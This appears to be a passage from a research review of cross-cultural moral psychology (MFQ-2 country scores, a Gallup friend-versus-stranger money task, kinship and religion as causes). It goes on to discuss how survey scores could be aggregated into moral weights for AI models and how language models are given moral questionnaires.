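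The groups rank in the same order on every foundation, but the gaps differ. Muslims score 0.46 points higher than the non-religious on care, 0.77 on authority, 0.97 on loyalty and 1.49 on purity. On authority, Christians are almost level with Muslims and far above the non-religious. Religion separates people much more on all three binding foundations than on care, whereas cultural distance separated them more only on purity and, to a lesser extent, loyalty.

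The team concludes that religion separated people more than nation did, and that people who share a religion are morally similar across borders. Its evidence is a statistical model in which the standard deviation was 2.16 between religions and 0.36 between nations. But 2.16 is too large to describe moral scores, because the three groups' averages are never more than 1.5 points apart. It seems to describe people's ratings of their own religiosity on a scale from 0 to 10, where we would expect Muslims and Christians to differ from people without a religion.

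The published averages support a weaker conclusion, since the three religious groups account for about 29 percent of the variation in purity scores and the 19 countries for about 30 percent. (Atari and colleagues report 46 percent for religion, but the three averages are too close together to produce that figure, given how much individuals vary.) Nationality explains slightly more of the variation than religion for loyalty and authority, and much more for care. It is still striking that three broad religious labels predict a person's purity score about as well as 19 nationalities do.

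Religion and nation also overlap heavily in this sample. About 84 percent of the Muslims lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, so the Muslim averages mostly reflect Arab countries. Nearly half of the Japanese respondents had no religion, and their low scores will have pulled down the non-religious averages on every scale except perhaps purity.

In the same model, the coefficient for care was slightly negative (−0.13). This means that among people of the same religion and country who have the same scores on the other five foundations, those who score higher on care are a little less religious. The claim that more religious people score lower on care comes from this result, but the result doesn't show that believers are less concerned about suffering. In the simple averages, both Christians and Muslims score higher on care than people with no religion.

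### Whether the foundations form two camps

In earlier research, the foundations had split into two groups, individualizing and binding, in Americans' answers but not in Iranians'. Atari and colleagues tested how common this split is by drawing a network for each country. The six foundations are points, and a line joins two of them if people who score high on one also tend to score high on the other, controlling for the other four. A program then looks for clusters of closely connected points.

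In the United States, the answers of 262,629 people to MFQ-1 on YourMorals.org showed the split. The answers of 515 Americans to a late draft of MFQ-2 showed a similar one, in which equality was grouped with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity.

In 16 of the 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. The paper reports two clusters in four samples but names only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, so "four" is presumably an error for three. Ireland and New Zealand split the same way as the United States. In Peru, equality and purity formed a cluster separate from the other four foundations, a pairing that the theory gives no reason to expect. In all three countries, the two clusters were still connected.

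Other studies have found similar results. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, a re-analysis of answers from more than 1,000 trainee teachers in Ghana, found the six foundations robust but no strong support for grouping them into individualizing and binding. The Turkish team had also preferred a single general factor.

Atari and colleagues suggest that the separation is a WEIRD phenomenon. Their results point to something narrower, because Belgium, France and Switzerland are rich Western democracies and also had a single cluster. Response style could also hide a real but modest split, because all six scores rise and fall together if some people in a country agree with everything and others hold back. Samples of about 205 people also make weak connections hard to detect.

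Still, the finding affects how to read the averages. In the United States, a person's strong concern about suffering is a poor guide to how they regard authority. In most of the other countries, someone with that concern probably respects authority as well. It would be a mistake to describe that person's morality as "binding" instead of "individualizing", since they score high on both.

The team also asked which foundation had the strongest connections to the others. It was authority in 14 countries, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. This "central" foundation is the best single clue to a respondent's other scores, but it isn't necessarily the one people consider most important. Authority was the most central foundation in Japan, for example, though its average score there was only 2.67.

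Care tended to be more central the further a country was from the United States, with a correlation of .76 across the 14 countries. The correlation for loyalty was .62. With so few countries, the true correlation for care could be anywhere from .36 to .92, but even .36 would be hard to reconcile with the view that care is a distinctively Western concern.

The same six concerns fitted the answers in all 19 countries reasonably well, but countries differed in how strongly people endorsed them and how closely they were connected. *Decoding morality across cultures*, a news report on the study (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), therefore goes too far in calling the foundations "not universal, but culture-dependent". Atari told Kara-Yakoubian, more cautiously, that endorsement varies across cultures and that the nature of morality "might" vary too.

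### Who is missing

The 19 countries have about 1.2 billion people, roughly a seventh of the world's population. The five most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia and Pakistan) are absent, and the sample includes nobody from South or Southeast Asia. The theory began with Brahmins in India, but the sample of 3,902 includes only 14 Hindus, along with 91 Buddhists.

Atari and colleagues write that their respondents in each country "were educated enough to complete the surveys online". This requirement excludes few adults in New Zealand but many in Nigeria. In Haidt's interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia, poorer and less educated adults condemned harmless offences far more often than students did. If the same holds in Nigeria or Peru, the online panels understate how strongly people there endorse purity and authority, and the differences between countries are larger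 than published. The team also notes that it reached nobody in small traditional communities that live by farming or foraging.

Language narrowed the samples further. Respondents in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa answered in English, and those in Peru in Spanish. The Belgian and Swiss respondents answered in French, although most Belgians speak Dutch and most Swiss speak German. Some panels also had uneven numbers of men and women, and only 38 percent of the Peruvian respondents were women. This probably had little effect on the scores, because men and women differed by at most 0.16 points on any foundation.

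The team's early rounds of item selection provide limited data on three missing populations. The volunteers who answered in September 2020 rated nearly all the statements that ended up in the final questionnaire. The averages below are calculated from the item scores for those statements in Atari and colleagues' supplement.

| Country | Respondents | Care | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
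| United States | 491 | 4.03 | 3.23 | 2.37 |
| India | 380 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
| Iran | 100 | 4.07 | 2.87 | 3.02 |

These are convenience samples, and nobody has checked whether the three countries' averages are comparable, so the figures are only suggestive. The Indian volunteers rated authority slightly above care, though the two were nearly equal in the previous round a month earlier (4.10 and 4.08). Mexico and Peru are the only two of the 19 countries where authority scored clearly above care. If India resembles them, a comparison without India leaves out over a billion people for whom authority may matter about as much as care.

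The Iranians scored between the Americans and the Indians on purity, but below both on authority. Their average for teaching children respect for authority was 2.13, against 3.13 in the United States. The word "authority" may have made them think of their government, or people who answer an American survey through social media may not be typical Iranians. Either way, volunteers from a country culturally distant from the United States don't necessarily score high on authority.

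## Evidence from other measures and possible causes of the differences

The scores of the 19 countries may partly reflect people's habit of agreeing, and the questions never force a choice. Economists can avoid both problems by asking people to divide a sum of money between someone close to them and a stranger.

### Dividing money between a friend and a stranger

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden added this task to the 2020 Gallup World Poll for *Universalism* (2025). Gallup interviewed nationally representative samples totaling 63,788 people in 60 countries, which hold about 85 percent of the world's population. These include the five most populous countries, all missing from the MFQ-2 comparison. Most interviews were by telephone, so respondents did not need to read or go online.

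The interviewer asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000 and had to divide all of it between two others with the same standard of living. In two questions, they divided it between a random stranger from their own country and someone closer, who might be a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In a final question, they divided it between someone from their own country and someone from anywhere in the world. The researchers converted the $1,000 into local currency and scaled it to national income.

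The score is the percentage that goes to the more distant person, so 50 means an equal split, which the researchers call universalism. Under their model, it shows relative weight directly:

share for the closer person = weight on the closer person ÷ (weight on the closer person + weight on the stranger)

A woman who weighs a friend's welfare twice as heavily as a stranger's would give the friend about $667. The average respondent gave the closer person 63 percent, which implies a weight about 1.7 times the stranger's. Overall generosity doesn't affect the split, because respondents cannot keep any of the money.

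Half of all decisions were equal splits, and 15 percent gave the closer person everything. Relatives got the most favourable treatment in 55 of the 60 countries. The researchers asked half the sample what they would do and the other half what would be morally right, and the closer person's share differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the two groups. So people who favour those close to them mostly seem to think they should, which supports the view that partiality can be a moral concern and not just a weakness.

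The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. Nationality explained only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals, compared with roughly 30 percent for purity scores on MFQ-2. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since each person made just three decisions, but people in the same country clearly disagree a great deal about what they owe to strangers.

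Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (universalism had a correlation of −.24 with income per head). Germany and France ranked in the lower third, while Nigeria, Zambia and Ethiopia were the three most universalist countries. *Variations in limited resources allocation towards friends and strangers*, a study of children and adolescents in seven societies, similarly found that the four African groups shared more equally with strangers than Russian children did.

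This fits only part of the questionnaire results. Egypt had the highest loyalty score on MFQ-2 and was the seventh least universalist country in the money task. Nigeria combined high loyalty scores with near-equal treatment of strangers. A person can believe strongly in standing by her own people and still think that a stranger should get half the money. Japan had the lowest loyalty score but was among the twelve least universalist countries, which makes it more likely that its low questionnaire scores reflect a cautious use of the scale. The money task cannot measure authority or purity, the concern that varied most with cultural distance.

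The measure has weaknesses. In 11 percent of decisions, people gave the stranger more than the closer person, and many of them had apparently misunderstood the question or had their answers recorded wrongly. Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of the 6.8 percent of respondents who did this consistently, and report that most results barely change without the correction. An equal split is also the easiest answer for someone who wants to end the call quickly. But universalism predicted about equally well in richer and poorer countries whether a person had recently helped a stranger, so hurried answers probably don't explain the African results.

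In rich Western countries, graduates were more universalist than other people, but in poor and middle-income countries they were less so. An online panel of educated Nigerians might therefore overstate how much Nigerians favour their own group, even if it understates their concern for purity.

Two other large studies suggest that countries share moral judgments but hold them with different strength. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but its strength varied with how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that whether people accept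 an inequality depends far more on its source than on the cost of reducing it. This agrees with the wide endorsement of proportionality on MFQ-2.

### Tight kinship

Researchers have proposed several causes for these differences. Cappelen and colleagues compared universalism with features of each country's past and present. The second column of figures adjusts for income per head.

| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | Adjusted for income |
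|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship among ancestors | −.18 | −.42 |
| Rate of cousin marriage today | −.32 | −.44 |
| Share of Christians | .45 | .55 |
| Ancestors' reliance on irrigation | −.33 | −.38 |
| Democracy | .22 | .42 |

Of the possible causes, kinship has the most developed theory. People who farm, trade and look after their sick within an extended family gain by favouring relatives and lose little by distrusting outsiders. People with small families need rules that strangers will also keep. Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, argues that loyalty, purity and public shame suit societies with extended families, while fairness, individual rights and private guilt suit those with small ones. He explains purity as a result of parents teaching disgust to keep their children healthy when nobody outside the family would help if they fell ill.

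Enke used records on 1,311 ethnic groups to measure how tight their kinship was before industrialization. A group scored higher if its people lived in extended families, moved in with parents after marriage, belonged to lineages and lived in clans. Among 28,432 migrants who had filled in MFQ-1, he then compared those who lived in the same country but came from different ones, which holds constant the laws and institutions around them. Migrants with the tightest ancestral kinship scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on loyalty and authority, relative to care and fairness, than those with the loosest. They scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on two purity items.

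The migrant evidence is limited because it comes from volunteers who answered MFQ-1, whose scores are hard to compare across groups. The loyalty and authority result is more reliable than the purity result because it is a difference between scores. Evidence that doesn't rely on questionnaires supports the same pattern. Anthropologists had rated 83 historical societies for loyalty to the local community, and those with the tightest kinship scored more than one standard deviation higher than those with the loosest. Taboos on sex after childbirth, Enke's historical measure of purity, also lasted longer in tight-kinship societies, although the difference roughly halved when he compared groups within the same continent.

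In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Henrich and colleagues propose that the Western Church loosened kinship ties in Western Europe by banning marriage between cousins. Schulz says in the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019) that European families were once organized much like families elsewhere. Between the Middle Ages and 1500, the ban forced people to marry outside their kin, and the large family networks broke up. The team also studied conduct and found, according to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), that diplomats in New York from countries with more cousin marriage got more parking tickets and paid fewer of them.

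The Church's influence is harder to establish than the link between kinship and morality. The tests of whether the Church changed psychology by changing kinship had little statistical power, and the communities that accepted its marriage rules may already have been changing for other reasons. A reviewer of Henrich's book on the subject, in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022), found the general conclusion convincing but thought one could quibble over whether Henrich had considered enough other variables.

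### Infectious disease

Disease could contribute to these differences in two ways. If purity began as a defence against infection, people might moralize it more where infection is common. Disease also makes travel and contact with strangers dangerous, which should keep people close to their kin.

Enke provides the best evidence for the second route. Ethnic groups living where the climate suits malaria and the tsetse fly, which carries sleeping sickness, had tighter kinship, including when he compared groups within Africa. His results for historical societies changed little when he adjusted for malaria, so kinship is not merely a proxy for disease. However, this evidence links disease to morality only through kinship, and the money task results fit it poorly. Malaria is common in Nigeria and Zambia, yet both were among the most universalist countries.

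In a more direct test, *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* failed to replicate earlier findings and concluded that epidemics and natural disasters do not predict collectivism. The paper warns that its method of adjusting for similarities between countries was crude and may have hidden a real effect. Collectivism is also different from purity, so the study does not rule out a link between infection and rules about food or sex.

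### Religious practice

Religious rules on sex, food and washing could directly explain believers' higher purity scores. Belief in a god who punishes wrongdoing could also lead people to treat strangers better, because they expect to be judged even when they are away from their own community.

In the money task, people who belonged to a religious denomination gave 1.2 percentage points less to the more distant person than others in their country did. But countries with more Christians were clearly more universalist. Both results can be true because individual believers everywhere may feel somewhat closer to their own group, while a high share of Christians in a country may reflect a long history of small families, or conditions in Latin America and Africa unrelated to doctrine.

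Cappelen and colleagues asked whether people belonged to a denomination but not how often they worshipped, and they had no answers on religion from five countries. A correlation also cannot show whether religious teaching makes people care about purity or whether people who care about purity are less likely to leave their religion.

### Wealth, markets and farming

Traders who cheat strangers lose them as customers, so growing trade should reward people who deal fairly with strangers. Wealth might also weaken loyalty by making people less dependent on their families.

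The money task results count against a simple version of this explanation. Richer countries were less universalist between groups at home (−.43) and no more universalist towards foreigners (−.01). Within countries, richer people were also slightly less universalist. However, income per head is a poor measure of market exchange, since a grain seller in Addis Ababa may bargain with more strangers in a day than an accountant in Zurich.

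Morality may also have affected wealth. Enke found that before the Industrial Revolution, tight kinship was almost unrelated to population density, the usual measure of prosperity for that period. Once industrialization made it more profitable to move, specialize and trade over long distances, tight-kinship societies fell behind. He argues that people who already followed universal rules gained more from the new technology.

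How people farmed may have mattered as much as how much they earned. Rice farmers who share a canal have to work more closely with their neighbours than farmers who rely on rain. Countries where people's ancestors irrigated more were less universalist. But irrigation was concentrated in parts of Asia and the Middle East, and other things those countries have in common could explain the difference.

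### Why 60 countries are fewer than 60 cases

The evidence on irrigation, cousin marriage and the share of Christians comes from correlations across at most 60 countries. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* points out that researchers usually treat nations as separate data points, although they are not statistically independent. Eight countries in the money task, from Mexico to Argentina, are Spanish-speaking and mostly Catholic because Spain once ruled them, and all eight were in the more universalist half. Because of this shared history, they may be closer to one piece of evidence than to eight that Christianity widens people's concern.

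If the 60 countries were independent, a correlation as strong as .42 would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. If they provided only as much independent information as 15 countries (an arbitrary figure), it would arise about once in eight.

Enke's study of migrants is less exposed to this problem because he compared people living in the same country, though their countries of origin are still related to one another. He also compared neighbouring ethnic groups in his historical data, but only for religion and government, because he had too few records on loyalty and purity. Kinship is therefore the best supported of the causes, but its link with purity is still open to doubt.

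### Whether the concerns change as countries grow richer

MFQ-2 is too recent to show moral change. In the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, Atari and Haidt leave tracking such change to future research and suggest using old texts as well as surveys. The British part of the World Values Survey now includes the MFQ-2 questions.

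Comparing generations gives the longest view in the money data. Cappelen and colleagues calculated the average national income over each respondent's lifetime, which for an 80-year-old goes back to about 1940, and tested whether the young differed more from the old in countries where income had risen faster. People whose lifetime average was twice as high gave strangers abroad roughly 1.8 percentage points more, but this estimate became too uncertain to rely on after adjusting for education and other personal characteristics. Universalism between groups at home did not change with lifetime income.

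Experience of democracy was a better predictor. The model predicts that someone who had lived entirely under full democracy would give about 4 points more to the stranger than someone who had lived entirely under full autocracy. This is one of the few results that depend on the corrected answers, because the estimate is not statistically significant in the raw data.

People aged 20 gave strangers 4.7 points more than people aged 80. If this gap is entirely generational, a country's average would rise by less than one point per decade as the young replace the old, compared with the 20-point gap between China and Ethiopia. If people become more partial as they age, the average would not rise at all. Either way, weights based on this measure would go out of date slowly.

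Enke's historical and modern data cover a longer period, but only at two points in time. Tight kinship was associated with loyalty and purity before industrialization and still is. Societies with tight kinship were once less likely to worship a god who judged human conduct, but people from such societies are now more likely to believe in hell. Differences in loyalty may therefore last for generations while religious beliefs change much faster. Purity scores, which depend mostly on attitudes to sex, may be less stable. If a country turned secular within thirty years, its purity score could fall long before its treatment of strangers changed, so the purity data behind a set of moral weights would need updating most often.

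## Turning survey scores into the weights of a world majority

A developer who wants an AI model to weigh care, loyalty, purity and the other concerns "as a world majority does" cannot read the weights directly from survey scores, even up-to-date ones. Seth Baum (2020) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to adopt. The designer has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision can change the result.

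"Weight" also has two meanings here, and an AI with a world majority's weights needs both. It can mean how much purity counts relative to care when an act serves one and violates the other, or how much Nigeria counts relative to Ireland when somebody adds up the world's opinions. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe that work on machine ethics mostly deals with combining moral considerations, while work on value alignment tends to rely on combining people's opinions, often only implicitly.

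### Whose views count

"World majority" could mean all living adults, everyone outside the WEIRD countries, or the people who use AI models. A developer who relied on MFQ-2 would in practice be defining it as the members of online survey panels in 19 countries, who are probably better educated than other people in their countries.

A count of today's adults also leaves out children, who will live longest with the results. Anyone who decides who is counted can influence the total. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people who want to bias an AI that follows society's combined values could try to change the makeup of society, through fertility policy or genocide. It seems more likely that whoever pays for the survey would bias it by choosing which countries to include.

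*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) concludes that social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective one, seems unable to settle these questions. Before people can vote on who should have a vote, somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote.

### One vote per person or per country

The average purity score of the 19 countries is 3.19 if every country counts equally, and about 3.3 if each counts in proportion to its population (using rough population figures). The average rises mainly because Nigeria has over 200 million people and Ireland about five million. The average care score hardly changes, from 3.96 to 3.98.

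The choice between counting countries and counting people matters more for claims about majorities. Ten of the 19 countries average above the scale's midpoint of 3 on purity, though one of them, Belgium, is above it by only 0.01. Those ten countries have nearly two thirds of the 19 countries' people. Purity therefore has a larger majority by population than by country, if we count everyone in those ten countries as supporting it.

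Adding India would change the total far more than either rule does. India has more people than the 19 countries combined, so with one vote per person the result would mostly reflect India's scores. India's average on the final questionnaire comes from at most 253 online volunteers, the total for India and Canada together in September 2021. One vote per country avoids depending so heavily on that small sample, but it gives a New Zealander several hundred times the influence of an Indian.

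The usual theoretical argument for combining everyone's preferences does not settle the matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes the approach, traces the argument to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that each person's preferences, and the AI's, are consistent enough to represent as maximizing expected utility. Assume also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI's preferences must then follow a weighted sum:

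AI's utility = w₁ × person 1's utility + w₂ × person 2's utility + … 

The weights stay the same whatever the outcome, but the theorem does not fix their size. Equal weights treat people equally only if their utilities are on the same scale. Survey scores have the same problem, because people who avoid extreme answers have less effect on the total.

### Average or median

An average of survey scores reflects how strongly each person feels, while the median is the score of the person in the middle.

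| | Care | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

Care ranks first by the average because Anna feels so strongly about it. Purity ranks first by the median and for two of the three people, so the median is closer to "what the majority thinks." The median is also harder to manipulate, since exaggerating an already high answer changes the average but not the median. But the average reflects a minority's strong objection, which someone worried about small communities might well want.

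Clear majorities can fail to produce a ranking of three concerns. Suppose one person ranks care above authority above purity, a second ranks authority above purity above care, and a third ranks purity above care above authority. Two of the three put care before authority, two put authority before purity, and two put purity before care, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids this kind of trouble entirely. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options only by how people order those two. With three or more options, the only rules that do all of this copy one person's ranking. In practice designers give up one of the conditions, and their choice affects the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in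 Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which the same individual rankings lead to different collective results under different rules.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) rejects averages, medians and popular votes because they discard people's knowledge of which values are useful where. A nurse may put obedience to the surgeon first during an operation and compassion first at the bedside afterwards. Averaging her answers would wrongly give an AI moderate respect for authority in both places.

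### Two conversions, worked for Egypt and New Zealand

A designer who has chosen a population and a way of combining people still has to turn average scores into weights for the six moral concerns. One method divides each of a country's six averages by their total, so the shares add up to 1. Another subtracts the country's mean across the six from each average. Egypt's averages add up to 25.10, with a mean of 4.18, and New Zealand's add up to 19.34, with a mean of 3.22.

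| Concern | Share, Egypt | Share, New Zealand | Distance from mean, Egypt | Distance from mean, New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .175 | .199 | +0.20 | +0.62 |
| Equality | .142 | .135 | −0.62 | −0.61 |
| Proportionality | .174 | .187 | +0.19 | +0.39 |
| Loyalty | .176 | .166 | +0.24 | 0.00 |
| Authority | .167 | .180 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| Purity | .167 | .133 | +0.01 | −0.64 |

Egyptians endorse care more strongly than New Zealanders do (4.38 against 3.84), but both methods give care more relative weight in New Zealand, and purity and loyalty more relative weight in Egypt.

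Relative to each country's own mean score, authority ranks higher in New Zealand than in Egypt, the reverse of the usual claim that traditional societies give it more weight than the liberal West. It sits exactly at the mean in Egypt and 0.26 above it in New Zealand, where its share is also larger. This is mostly because New Zealanders score so low on purity and equality that their mean drops, which makes their other concerns look high by comparison. The usual claim holds if authority is compared with care alone, because authority is 0.20 below care in Egypt and 0.36 below it in New Zealand. The direction of the difference therefore depends on what the designer compares authority with, and any claim that Egyptians "weigh authority more" should state the comparison.

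Shares depend on how the researchers happened to number the scale. If they had labelled the same five answers 0 to 4, purity's share in New Zealand would fall from .133 to .118 with no change in anyone's answers. Shares are also nearly equal. Six equal weights would be .167 each, and every share in the table is within about .035 of that, so an AI using these shares would treat the six concerns almost alike in either country.

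Distances from the mean don't depend on how the scale is numbered, and the subtraction cancels a habit of answering uniformly high or low. But some distances are negative, and a weight of −0.64 would make purity a reason to do the impure thing. The designer therefore has to add a constant or apply some other formula, and that choice is as arbitrary as the numbering of the scale.

### Measuring choices between concerns

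Neither conversion measures what people do when two concerns conflict, because MFQ-2 never asks them to choose. To find out, researchers would have to make people choose between cases. Suppose a father has quarrelled with his sister and told his grown-up daughter not to visit her, and the aunt is now ill. Care favours a visit and authority favours staying away. The researchers can vary how ill the aunt is and how firmly the father has spoken, and ask many people what the daughter should do. A simple model of the answers is:

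chance of choosing the visit = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

d = care weight × seriousness of the illness − authority weight × firmness of the order

When d is 0, people split evenly. If they split evenly between a level 2 illness and a level 4 order, then 2 × care weight = 4 × authority weight, so care weighs twice as much as authority. People who tend to agree with everything can't agree with both options, which removes much of the response-style problem. The money task in the Gallup poll used the same principle, but with a friend and a stranger instead of two concerns.

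*Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) describes how Noothigattu and colleagues built a model of aggregated moral preferences from answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. But crashes involve little filial duty and no chastity, so the model would capture little about how people weigh those values.

Forced choices would still leave two problems. The researchers choose the levels of illness and firmness, and people in Lagos may see a father's order as more serious than people in Wellington do, even before weighing it against anything else. The resulting weight could also apply only to fathers and aunts. If people weigh authority differently at work, at home and in a temple, as the nurse does in the operating theatre and on the ward, no single number describes how they weigh it.

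### Scores for India, China and Indonesia

The final MFQ-2 has no comparable national samples from the largest countries, so researchers have tried to get foundation scores from a survey that does cover them. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) checked whether AI models that interpret pictures assign values to people as surveys would predict. They compared the results with the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which had 97,220 respondents in 66 countries.

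Three AI models independently sorted 239 of the survey's questions by moral foundation, and the researchers kept the 88 on which at least two models agreed. They then compared the resulting country scores with MFQ-2 averages in the 15 countries that appear in both datasets. The correlations below compare how the two measures rank the countries, so 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Foundation | Questions kept | Correlation with MFQ-2 |
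|---|---|---|
| Authority | 17 | .90 |
| Purity | 24 | .88 |
| Loyalty | 15 | .84 |
| Proportionality | 10 | −.18 |
| Equality | 12 | −.29 |
| Care | 10 | −.48 |

Howard and colleagues kept only the first three. Of the 12 questions in the dropped equality measure, six are about women and men, such as whether men make better political leaders, while the MFQ-2 equality questions are about equal incomes. The dropped care measure includes questions on the environment, the death penalty and state aid for the unemployed, which are only loosely related to comforting people in pain. The negative correlation for care could mean that these questions don't measure care well, that high MFQ-2 care scores partly reflect a readiness to agree, or both.

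The match for purity is good partly because the two measures share a bias. Ten of the 24 purity questions are about religion, including whether people believe in God, and eight are about sex, marriage or homosexuality. None are about food or corpses. The mapping therefore brings back the problem with MFQ-1's item on God's approval, which the revised questionnaire had removed.

The study reports the following scores for six countries. Most are negative because of how the survey numbers its answers, and a score closer to zero means stronger endorsement. The columns use different mixtures of scales, so scores can't be compared across columns.

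| Country | Purity | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −0.92 | −1.02 | −0.43 |
| Morocco | −1.23 | −1.12 | −0.57 |
| China | −1.45 | −1.45 | −0.41 |
| Brazil | −1.58 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| United States | −2.11 | −1.50 | −0.93 |
| Germany | −2.71 | −1.45 | −1.31 |

India endorses all three concerns strongly, which agrees with the volunteers' MFQ-2 answers. China has the strongest endorsement of authority of the six, but its loyalty score is the same as Germany's, and its purity score falls between Morocco's and Brazil's. The authority questions include confidence in the police, the army, the government and parliament, so China's score may reflect trust in the state, or caution about criticizing it to an interviewer, more than respect for elders. China's purity score may understate its concern for purity, since a person can care about purity without believing in God. There are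 no MFQ-2 averages for China to check either possibility.

Indonesia is among the survey's 66 countries, so the same method could give it scores for loyalty, authority and purity, though the study doesn't include it in its comparison of countries. These scores would show roughly where Indonesia stands beside Morocco or the United States. They could not show how Indonesians weigh any of the three against care, because the method has no usable score for care and both conversions in the previous table need all six averages. For China and Indonesia, the available evidence covers only how much people endorse the foundations, so a developer who claimed to know a world majority's relative weights would be guessing about well over a billion and a half people.

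### Why high averages may not add up to a majority

Even if every country had good scores, those scores might not yield a majority for any particular answer, because people within each country differ so much.

In Mexico, authority scores 0.17 points above care on average, but individual scores typically vary by 0.7 or 0.8 points around each average. The published averages don't show how strongly the two scores are correlated. If we assume a moderate correlation of .5, about six in ten Mexicans score higher on authority than on care. Under the same assumption, about six in ten Egyptians score higher on care. A designer who ranked the concerns by national averages would therefore get the order wrong for roughly 40 percent of the people in either country.

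People divide again when they move from concerns to answers. Suppose nearly everyone in a country scores both care and authority above 4, and people there are asked whether a woman of 24 should take a job in another city against her father's wishes. Perhaps 35 percent say she should stay, 30 percent say she should go, 25 percent say she should get an uncle to persuade her father, and 10 percent say she should wait a year. No answer has a majority, so an AI that inferred "she should stay" from the high authority scores would be giving the view of about a third of the population.

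Developers can still find majorities by asking people about the actual proposal. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* also describes an investment game in which Koster and colleagues trained an AI model on people's preferences, and most participants supported the model's way of redistributing wealth. This is good evidence of a majority on one question, which a questionnaire about general concerns could not have supplied.

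### World, country or person

The main reason for using a global reference population is that a few companies build models for people in almost every country. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that we need to agree collectively on principles for AI if some people are not simply to impose their views on others. But a world majority can impose its views too. An Irish atheist has no more reason to accept Nigeria's and Egypt's average on chastity than an Egyptian has to accept California's. The argument also requires principles that people agree on, and people may not agree on a survey average.

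A more practical reason is that people disagree about ethics, so developers need some procedure for combining their views. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* quotes Prasad, who calls social choice "a necessary tool" for this reason. But this reason applies to a single city or country as much as to the whole world. Supporters could also cite *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), which says that a transparent method lets people see how much their values count, and that social choice can balance majority and minority interests. A plain average does little to balance those interests.

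The global case is stronger for a modest claim, that an AI would be out of step with people almost everywhere if it gave no weight to a brother's loyalty or a grandmother's wishes. Care averaged above the midpoint in all 19 countries, and loyalty and authority did so in all but Japan. The modest claim doesn't require exact weights or a choice between averages and medians.

Supporters of a national reference can say that advice has to work where people live. A couple planning a wedding in Rabat have to deal with Moroccan relatives, law and expectations, so an answer averaged over the world would suit them badly. Critics can reply that a country is a poor stand-in for a culture. Atari and Haidt warn against the "country as culture" oversimplification in their essay for the UK World Values Survey. Roughly 70 percent of the variation in purity scores on MFQ-2 lies within countries, so a secular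 Nigerian and a devout Irishwoman would both get answers weighted for their neighbours' values instead of their own.

A personal reference avoids that problem, and the user's own weights seem the best ones to use for a choice that mainly affects the user, such as whether to keep a fast. But many moral questions are about somebody else. If a father asks whether to stop his daughter from seeing a friend, his weights would decide a matter in her life. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* adds that aligning powerful models requires broad coordination, which separate settings for each user would not provide. A personal reference is also hard to measure. An AI that has only a few messages from someone is likely to guess the rest from their language or country, which gives the user a national reference they didn't choose.

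## How language models answer the questionnaires and whether their answers can be shifted

A developer would not need to calculate weights if a language model already answered moral questions as a world majority does, or did so when told to. Researchers test both possibilities by giving models questionnaires written for people and comparing their scores with people's.

### Giving a model a questionnaire

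Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They sent each model one MFQ-2 statement at a time with the five answer options and told it to reply only with a number from 1 to 5. Because models can reply differently to the same prompt, the researchers repeated every question 20 times and averaged the replies.

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, avoided the repetition by reading the probability a model gives to each digit before it produces one. If a model gives 3 a probability of .1, 4 a probability of .6 and 5 a probability of .3, its score for that item is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. This method is very sensitive to small details of the prompt. One model chose 1 almost every time until they added the Norwegian word for "answer" at the end.

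Researchers then compare the model's scores with people's, as Howard and colleagues did for models that interpret pictures. Haslett's team adjusted every set of answers to have the same mean and spread, so their comparison covers relative weight but not overall endorsement.

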